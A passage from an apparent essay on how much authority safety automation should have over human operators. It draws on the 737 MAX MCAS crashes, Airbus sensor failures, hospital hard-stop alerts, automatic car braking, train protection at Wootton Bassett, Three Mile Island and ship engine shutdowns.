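The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward. In tight turns and close to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) (FAA, 2020). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder, as on the older model. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

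Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser. They trim the aircraft by using switches on the control wheel to move the whole stabiliser, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators can't make up for it.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up while the reading stayed high, MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation but nothing limited the total.

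### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than its right because a repair shop had miscalibrated the left one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, gives a second-by-second timeline of the flight. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes, and at one point the low-speed and overspeed markings on the captain's display merged.

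MCAS first acted about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps had retracted. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and, eleven seconds after MCAS acted, began trimming the nose up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but the crew had no way of knowing that. When the flaps retracted a second time, MCAS resumed. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the captain kept trimming it back up. Meanwhile the first officer was answering the controller and looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he could not find at first. That checklist dealt with the alerts, but the trim was the more urgent problem.

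The captain then handed over control, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. In one 48-second period after that, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for only ten. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

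Another crew had landed the same aircraft safely the evening before with the same fault. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), that captain saw the trim moving by itself and used two cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped them.

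The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no knowledge of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for this, since the next crew failed to do so the following morning. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recognise the fault and use the cut-out. Until Boeing changed the software, safety depended on pilots doing this in time.

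### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The NTSB found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) provides enough detail for a timeline starting when MCAS first acted.

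| Time since first activation | What happened | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 2.1 units, from 4.6 |
| 14 seconds | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS acts again; captain trims against it for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | Crew uses the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Electric trim is working again; two brief nose-up inputs follow | 2.3 |
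| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | Recording ends in a steep dive | |

As at Jakarta, the stick shaker was active and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The ground proximity warning system also sounded "Don't sink" and displayed "Pull up". These terrain alerts were correct, because MCAS was flying the aircraft towards the ground.

The crew identified the right switches in 38 seconds, but the cut-out only stopped MCAS from adding more nose-down trim. It left the stabiliser where it was and disconnected the thumb switches that could have moved it back quickly. The crew could then move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel, which the first officer tried and said was not working.

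The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots at the first activation to 332 at the cut-out. Air loads grow roughly with the square of speed, so they rose by about half. Pulling back on the column loaded the stabiliser further and made the trim wheel harder to turn. Holding the nose up took 80 to 110 pounds of force, and the nose dropped whenever only one pilot was pulling.

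For three minutes, the two pilots were unable to correct a problem that MCAS had created in nine seconds. They apparently reconnected the electric trim, presumably because they could not raise the nose otherwise, and this also reconnected MCAS. Its last activation put the aircraft into a dive that reached 500 knots, and all 157 people on board died.

### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS acting when it shouldn't and classed it as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". NTSB investigators found that this classification relied on assumptions about pilots, which FAA guidance allowed Boeing to make. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted trim and immediately trim away the extra force. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and use the cut-out.

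Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a mistaken MCAS activation by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have done. The test left out the faulty sensor, so the stick shaker did not activate and the instruments did not disagree. The test pilots only had to interpret the turning trim wheel and the increasingly heavy column.

The pilots in the two accidents took 11 and 14 seconds to start trimming, and only one of the crews used the cut-out. The fault did not match the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which described continuous movement, because MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot trimmed. Jalaeian and colleagues warn designers that too many signals can keep users from telling which ones matter. In both aircraft, the pilots felt a false stall warning through the controls while the trim wheel moving beside their knees indicated the real danger.

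Ignorance of MCAS explains part of the delay. The Indonesian report, quoted in the trade publication AIN (2019), found that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder to respond properly. The NTSB pointed out that operators had had information about MCAS for four months by the time of the Ethiopian crash. That may be why the second crew found the cut-out, but the hand wheel was still hard to turn.

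The Indonesian investigators, as quoted by AIN, concluded that incorrect assumptions about crews had also made reliance on one sensor seem appropriate, and that the design "met all certification requirements". In the break-even condition, Boeing had assigned a low value to c, the cost of a wrong intervention, because it counted on an override that pilots could not use reliably.

### Limiting what the software can do

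The MCAS redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not act. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The crew gets a message that the system has failed but does not have to act on it.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and trimming no longer resets it. It also stops if the stabiliser moves too far from a reference position, so the pilot can always control the nose with the column alone. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down a wrong trim command from either. The warning that the sensors disagree is now standard, whereas before it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

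The FAA required that safe recovery from any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This went further than adding a second sensor. If both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS could still act wrongly, but only once and by an amount the pilot could overcome. The changes also included new training and eight new or revised procedures.

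### False data in aircraft with three sensors

Airbus aircraft have three angle-of-attack sensors, so their computers can outvote one that disagrees. Two serious incidents showed how voting can fail.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes, including very high angles of attack. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It lost 650 feet and briefly reached minus 0.8 g, throwing people who weren't wearing seat belts into the ceiling. A smaller plunge followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

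The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the plunge to the way the computers rejected bad values. When a reading differed too much from the other two, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to using current readings. This dealt with a single spike, but the computers accepted a second one if it was present exactly as the 1.2 seconds ended. In December 2008, before Airbus rewrote the software, another Qantas A330 had the same kind of failure. Its crew followed a new procedure and switched off the faulty unit, and the aircraft did not plunge.

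On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor's reading, which was correct. The angle at which stall protection begins gets smaller as an aircraft goes faster, and near 31,000 feet it fell below the frozen reading. The stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled off by holding the sidestick back.

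The protection was still active, so the pilot had to keep holding the sidestick back. After exchanging messages with the airline's engineers, the crew switched off two of the three air data units. The computers could no longer compare readings, so they switched to a control mode without that protection, and the aircraft flew normally. Nobody was hurt. A month later, the European regulator made the procedure mandatory and warned that at worst even holding the sidestick fully back might not stop the descent. The pilots could disable this hard limit only indirectly, by cutting off some of the data it needed.

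On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down with its autopilot engaged, injuring several people. In an emergency directive the following month, the European regulator named a malfunctioning flight-control computer as a possible contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in such computers. More sensors would not have prevented this kind of fault. About 6,000 aircraft needed a software or hardware change.

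### Why a wrong push down is worse than a wrong pull up

| | 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Qantas A330, 2008 | Lufthansa A321, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One in use, and it was wrong | Three, with one sending false spikes | Three, with two frozen alike |
| Wrong action | Repeated nose-down trim soon after take-off | Two short plunges from cruising height | Steady nose-down command during the climb |
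| Recognition | Hard, under a stall warning and conflicting instruments | Unmistakable, but the cause was obscure | Clear movement, but the cause was obscure |
| Override | Thumb switches interrupted it; the cut-out stopped it but left the trim wrong | Sidestick worked again after a moment | Sidestick held it off; switching off data units ended it |
| Result | 346 dead | At least 119 injured | No injuries |

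The aircraft's height separates the fatal cases from the others at least as clearly as the quality of the override does. The Lufthansa crew had time to consult engineers because they were five miles up. The Ethiopian crew were about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they used the cut-out. A loss of 650 feet, as on the Qantas flight, would have taken more than two fifths of that height.

A wrong pull-up high above the ground turns speed into height, and the crew can regain the speed by lowering the nose. An airliner flying at 450 knots that climbs 1,000 feet without extra thrust slows to about 424 knots. A long climb carries the same dangers as obeying a false "Pull up" alert at cruising height, but it usually leaves the crew more room below. A wrong push down uses up that room and adds speed, which on the 737 MAX made the manual trim wheel harder to turn.

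When triggered for no reason, automatic terrain recovery pulls the aircraft up, while stall protection pushes it down. Near the ground, faulty stall protection can therefore cause the kind of crash that terrain systems exist to prevent. It is reasonable to require better evidence before a computer lowers the nose at 1,500 feet than before it raises the nose there, as long as the aircraft has enough speed to climb.

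### Counting the accidents that did not happen

Defenders of machine authority reply that these were faults of sensing and design, which engineers can correct. They can add that MCAS was not a hard limit. Boeing introduced it to make the column feel right, and pilots could interrupt it at any moment with a thumb switch. Boeing's philosophy gave pilots final authority, but the company made MCAS very hard to override completely. This is weak evidence against the hard protection on an Airbus.

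The Airbus record is much better. The Australian investigators knew of no other case in which the flaw behind the Qantas plunges had affected an aircraft's path, in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. With one event in that many hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in six million hours, which is still low. Such events have to be weighed against the stalls that the protections prevented, but nobody has a good count of those. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back, does not stall and lands safely may not file a report. Flight recorders can show how often a protection acted, but counting those cases as saves raises the same problem as with Auto GCAS.

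Comparing the known failures with an unknown number of rescues makes automation look worse than it is. But a safety assessment made beforehand can understate the risk, because it includes only the faults that engineers have thought of. Nobody had anticipated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, for example. Billings's argument for keeping a pilot on board, that designers can't foresee everything, applies to protective software too. But a pilot who has to diagnose such a fault before stopping the software, and is then left with a barely controllable aircraft, is a poor safeguard against it.

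### Limits that move with the fault

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, describe a fault in the limits themselves. In the systems they study, the aircraft responds to the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's. A supervisory program restricts the automation's share, for example by keeping the pilot's workload between two bounds, since too little work can leave a pilot inattentive. They define workload as

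w = y² + (dy/dt)²

where y is the pilot's command. The pilot reacts to how the aircraft is moving, and the automation affects that movement. If the automation starts giving bad commands, the workload changes, the bounds adjust to the new workload, and the program keeps letting the bad commands through.

Their solution is to run a model of the same pilot flying the same aircraft without help. The bounds follow the workload in the model, which the fault can't reach. A further condition keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one:

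eᵀWe ≤ η²

Here e is the difference between the two aircraft-and-pilot states, W weights it by its effect on the pilot's commands, and η sets how large it may become. The program can always meet these conditions by cutting the assistance to zero. Uzun and Yildiz tested the program in a simulation of an F-16 following a moving pitch target, with a mathematical model as the pilot. The figures are changes in tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

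| Assistance | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limit removed most of the harm from faulty assistance, but also more than half the benefit of good assistance. The original MCAS had a cruder form of the same weakness, because each new command started from wherever the last one had left the stabiliser. The redesign measures from a reference position, so the limit stays fixed.

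The simulated faults were all in the automation's commands. The program still received correct information about the aircraft, unlike the automation on the 737 MAX, which received false information. The method also treats what the pilot would do alone as the safe standard. This suits a system that helps a competent pilot fly more accurately, but it would restrict a system meant to rescue a pilot. With such a limit, Auto GCAS could not have pulled the unconscious student out of the dive over Arizona, because the standard would have been the aircraft's path without help, which led into the ground.

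## Forced compliance in hospitals, on roads, on railways and in power plants

A pilot who disconnects faulty automation still has to keep the aircraft flying. Most other operators can stop and ask someone, so it should be easier to require them to comply with an automated system. Hospitals, carmakers and railways have made overrides harder to use, limited them or given control of them to a second person, and some have measured the results.

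### A block on a dangerous prescription

Hospital software checks drug orders and warns of dangerous combinations, but clinicians can dismiss most of these warnings with a click. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller pooled analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

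As with pilots, the overall override rate is a poor measure of how often people ignore the alerts that matter. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that estimates of inappropriate overrides ran from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of hospital clinicians who overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. They were nearly always right to dismiss warnings about duplicate drugs or allergies, but mostly wrong to dismiss warnings about the patient's age or kidney function. Enforcing every alert would therefore block many good prescriptions, so it makes more sense to enforce a few well-chosen ones.

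Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, chose an alert that seemed ideal for forced compliance. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with it makes bleeding much more likely. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres either to a new block or to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

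Penn Medicine describes the block as a "nearly hard stop". A soft stop warns the clinician, and a hard stop refuses the order. This one refused the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the method for doing so was deliberately inconvenient. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy.

The trial began in August 2006 and produced 342 alerts in six months. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of the 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of the 148 without it (13.5%).

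The university's review board then stopped the trial because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people", as Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* noted. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

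At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 blocked orders anyway, so the block changed about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 or so of those changes. That could be worthwhile if the changes prevented several serious bleeds, but the researchers measured prescriptions and had far too few patients to tell. The harm from a wrong intervention, which is one term in the break-even condition, is usually small here because most patients can take another antibiotic. For a patient with a dangerous infection or a clot, it may be as great as the harm from the bleed.

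Every abandoned order also counts as a success under the ten-minute measure, although a block can prevent a drug combination without helping the clinician decide which drug to drop. A later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describes the warfarin delays as inadvertent discontinuation, so some clinicians apparently stopped a drug that the patient needed.

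### What clinicians do about hard stops

Other hospitals have had better results. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 studies, most of which reported improvements. The Yale researchers counted an alert as a hard stop if it prevented an action altogether or required a third party to override it. Hard stops outperformed soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. Strom's trial was stopped because of harm to patients, but none of these four studies compared how often patients were harmed.

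Some clinicians found ways around the stops. After one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a standard form, they avoided the form and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, researchers suspected clinicians of entering false data to keep a value below the level that triggered the stop. In a third, doctors took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left contradictory information in the patient's record. A soft stop at least leaves an accurate record that the doctor disagreed. Hospitals that had tested their stops with users and revised them reported better acceptance, and one study attributed this acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared.

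A recent study shows how hard it is to judge whether a block has helped patients. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) examines alerts meant to stop doctors at a 652-bed hospital from testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in patients taking laxatives. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, and people who carry the bacterium can test positive without being ill from it. Of 89 patients who had tested positive, 35 had taken laxatives in the previous 48 hours.

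The hospital first tried a soft stop. For six months, a physician also contacted every doctor who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The infection rate did not change. It fell significantly when a hard stop then blocked all such tests. However, the rate counts positive tests, so it would fall even if the block were preventing doctors from finding real infections. The hospital also had a reason to want fewer positives, because high rates bring financial penalties.

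Research on ordinary alerts also seldom reports what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Randomised trials found better prescribing less often (eight of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56).

### Cars that brake for the driver

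Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't done enough. European Union law requires AEB on every new car, and since July 2026 it has also required the system to brake for pedestrians and cyclists.

The same law, Regulation 2019/2144, requires carmakers to let drivers override the braking. The UN technical standard for these systems suggests pressing the accelerator right down or using the indicator as signs that the driver is aware of the danger. Switching AEB off is harder. Drivers can do it only when the car is standing still and only through a complicated sequence of actions, and the system comes back on the next time they start the car.

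Automatic braking combined with a warning appears to prevent about twice as many collisions as a warning alone. Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without these systems in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). A warning alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and a warning with automatic braking by 50%. If both designs detected the same dangers, drivers responded well enough to a little over half of the useful warnings. This is only a rough estimate of the driver's part in Inagaki and Sheridan's model, because the warning comes earlier than the braking and the two groups of cars had different owners.

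Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved slowly. A 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers pool data with the US government, found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%.

Cars also sometimes brake automatically when there is no obstacle ahead. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such braking. Complaints give only a lower limit on its frequency, since most drivers who get a brief fright probably never report it to a regulator.

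False braking becomes harder to avoid at high speed. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. To steer around an obstacle by moving a distance w sideways, with a sideways acceleration b, it needs about v√(2w/b). The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the steering distance grows only in proportion to it. If the obstacle is stationary and the car can brake at 0.9 g or move six feet sideways at 0.6 g, then above about 31 mph it must start braking while there is still room to steer around the obstacle.

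| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to steer around |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 feet | 29 feet |
| 62 mph | 143 feet | 72 feet |

At 25 mph, by the time the computer has to brake to avoid a collision, it is too late to steer around the obstacle. Like Auto GCAS, the computer can therefore wait until an attentive driver would have acted. At 62 mph, it has to brake while the driver still has 71 feet left to begin steering, so it will sometimes interrupt a driver who would have avoided the obstacle. It can prevent these interruptions by braking later, but then it will only make the collision less severe.

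This is the main technical difficulty with the American rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, start braking at up to 90 mph when a collision with one is imminent, and detect pedestrians in darkness. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association called the rule "disastrous", predicted that it would endlessly frustrate drivers, and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court has put the case on hold.

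On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA said that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay "unnecessary" and said it endangered everyone on the road.

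The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. People in a car without a brake pedal would lose the most familiar override in road transport.

### Why speed limiters still let drivers speed

Speed assistance works out the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. The EU has required it on all new cars since July 2024. When the car exceeds the limit, the system can beep, vibrate, push back against the driver's foot or reduce power. Drivers can always go faster by pressing harder on the accelerator, so the system is soft protection at most. They can also switch it off for the rest of the journey.

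A limiter that drivers could not override would probably save more lives. In *Intelligent speed adaptation*, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate (2005) predicted that fitting one to every car in Britain would reduce injury crashes by 20% and fatal crashes by 37%. They expected about half of that benefit from a system that only told drivers the limit. These forecasts, based on the link between speed and crashes, are weaker evidence than the crash counts for AEB.

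The forecasts also depend on the car identifying the speed limit correctly. A car could pass the EU's approval test while being wrong for up to 10% of the distance driven. If it was on a motorway but detected the limit for a slower road alongside, a hard limit would hold the driver at that lower speed among fast traffic, with no way to override it. Soft protection lets the driver correct the error by pressing the accelerator, but it also lets drivers speed deliberately, so a hard limit would become much easier to defend if the data improved.

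The difference in treatment between braking and speed assistance fits the simulator studies, in which drivers more readily accepted a car that braked for them than one that blocked their steering. Emergency braking does something the driver has neglected to do, and most drivers will rarely experience it, whereas a speed limiter opposes what the driver is doing, possibly several times a journey.

### Trains that stop at a red signal

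A train takes so long to stop that a driver who brakes only on seeing a red signal may be too late. Drivers therefore rely on the signal before it, which shows a caution. Britain has two systems for drivers who miss the caution.

The older system, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), sounds a horn as the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, or certain speed restrictions. If the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds, the system applies the brakes. Pressing the button shows that the driver is awake enough to respond, but not that they have understood the warning. In 1999 a driver acknowledged the warnings but passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another train, killing 31 people.

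The newer Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes without asking. It stops a train that passes a protected signal at red, and it checks the speed of an approaching train at one or more fixed points. The principle resembles that of Auto GCAS. If a train can reliably slow at a rate a, and the place where it must stop is a distance d away, it is still safe as long as

v² ≤ 2ad

TPWS checks this only at its fixed points, using a preset speed at each. More advanced train protection calculates the permitted speed continuously.

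After either system applies the brakes, the driver must stop the train and contact the signaller, so the driver can't authorise an exception alone. The signaller can see where the other trains are, and the two have time to talk because a stationary train is normally in little danger.

Stopping a train is usually safe, but it can be dangerous during a fire in a tunnel. In November 2000 a funicular train caught fire in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria. The fire damaged the hydraulic system, the loss of pressure made the train stop automatically, and 155 people died. For this reason, drivers of many modern trains can override a passenger's emergency alarm until the train is out of a tunnel.

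### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive *Tangmere* was pulling a 13-coach charter train from Bristol towards Southend. The locomotive was built in 1947, but its owners had fitted it with both AWS and TPWS. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs what happened.

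The train was travelling at 59 mph when the horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction. The driver had 2.7 seconds to acknowledge it and took 4.1, so the brakes came on. He should have stopped and called the signaller. Instead he indicated the problem to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened a valve called the isolating cock. This released the brakes about 12 seconds after they had been applied, when the train had slowed by only 8 mph.

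During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time to warn of a signal at caution, which meant that the next signal was red. The driver acknowledged it within half a second. RAIB found that activity in the cab had distracted him from the signal itself, and that he had misunderstood the warning, possibly because the speed restriction's sign was in the wrong place. The horn made the same sound for a speed restriction as for a signal at caution, just as "Pull up" is used for two different dangers.

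The crew wanted to cancel one brake application, but the open cock also stopped TPWS from applying the brakes. At a checkpoint before the red signal, TPWS correctly detected that the train was travelling at 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit for a passenger train, and sent a brake command, but the brakes did not apply. The driver eventually saw the red signal and braked fully, probably no more than 230 metres before it. The train stopped 550 metres beyond the signal, across the junction. Another passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before *Tangmere* passed the signal. Nobody was hurt.

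The cock was there so that crews could keep the train's air brakes working when AWS was faulty or another locomotive was pulling *Tangmere*. They were supposed to close a second valve as well, which would have silenced both AWS and TPWS and made it obvious that they were off. With only the cock open, both systems continued to sound and light up normally but could not apply the brakes.

Someone had also opened the cock twice earlier that day in a depot, each time after the brakes applied because a different driver had not acknowledged a warning in time. RAIB concluded that this was almost certainly an accepted practice among some crews on the locomotive. They wanted to avoid delays, and they saw the braking as a nuisance because the horn was badly placed and its warnings were easy to miss.

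A plastic seal on the cock was meant to show if anyone had used it. The examiner who had checked the locomotive said he had fitted one, but the firemen who opened the cock said they had found none. A seal cannot stop a crew willing to break it, and deters them only if someone checks for broken seals and acts on them. RAIB blamed a weak safety culture at the operator, West Coast Railways. The rail regulator banned the company from the main line in February 2016 and let it return in late March, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB demands West Coast Railway safety review after Wootton Bassett SPAD* (2016).

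European car rules avoid two of these faults. Overriding one emergency braking does not disable the next, and if a driver switches the system off, it comes back on when the car is restarted, whereas *Tangmere*'s cock stayed open until somebody closed it.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

Control rods can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. At first this heat is about 6% of full power, which is enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. A safe shutdown therefore requires pumps to keep working long afterwards.

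American regulations incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. If low pressure starts the emergency pumps and the pressure then briefly recovers, the pumps must not stop by themselves just because the low-pressure signal has gone. Only a deliberate action by the operators can return the system to normal.

The standard expressly permits operators to intervene deliberately, although this sounds like forced compliance. It prevents the automation, but not the operators, from reversing a decision.

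On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it was closed.

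Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank while the reactor was losing coolant. After about two and a half minutes, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, and about half of the reactor core melted.

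The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is one of the strongest cases against operator authority in any industry, because the automatic system responded correctly and the operators overrode it. They had hours to notice their mistake, so lack of time was not the main problem. Like the captain at Mount Salak, they had a plausible explanation for what they saw and no reliable instrument to check it against.

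However, the automation could not have stopped the leak. Somebody had to realise that the valve was open and close a second valve behind it. A supervisor who had recently arrived did this more than two hours into the leak, after the crew had failed to. Locking the operators out of all the controls would have kept the pumps running but let the leak continue.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told operators of similar plants to leave the pumps running until their instruments showed that certain conditions were met. One was that the coolant be at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point, which would rule out the steam that had misled the crew. Operators could still stop the pumps, but no longer because of the level in one tank alone. German designers have also followed a rule that protection systems must cope with an accident for 30 minutes before anyone has to act, which gives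 operators time to understand what has happened.

### Ships that may have to sacrifice an engine

Ships also have automatic systems that slow or stop the engine if its oil pressure falls or its cooling fails, before the damage spreads. This is usually the right response in open water, because the ship can drift while the crew repairs the engine. Near rocks or in a narrow channel, the ship may need a few more minutes of power, even if running the engine ruins it.

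SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires the automation to warn the officer on the bridge of an impending engine slowdown or shutdown in time for the officer to assess the ship's situation. It must also give the officer a chance to intervene, unless intervening would soon destroy the engine, as in an overspeed. Billings, by contrast, wanted a jet's crew to be able to override even overspeed protection on their last working engine.

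A shutdown can itself put a ship in danger. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast when its generators stopped, with more than 1,300 people on board. Norwegian investigators found that the tanks held too little lubricating oil for such rough seas, and that the engines' oil pressure had dropped as the ship rolled. The ship drifted to about a ship's length from running aground before the crew restored enough power to move away. Overriding the shutdown might have given the crew more time, but engines soon fail without proper lubrication, so keeping more oil in the tanks would have been a much better safeguard.

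In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it approached the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Its main engine shut down automatically after its cooling-water pump stopped. A few minutes later the ship hit the bridge, which collapsed and killed six workers. A running engine might not have prevented this, since the ship had also lost steering for part of that time. But an engine's protection system measures oil, water and speed, so it cannot detect a bridge ahead.

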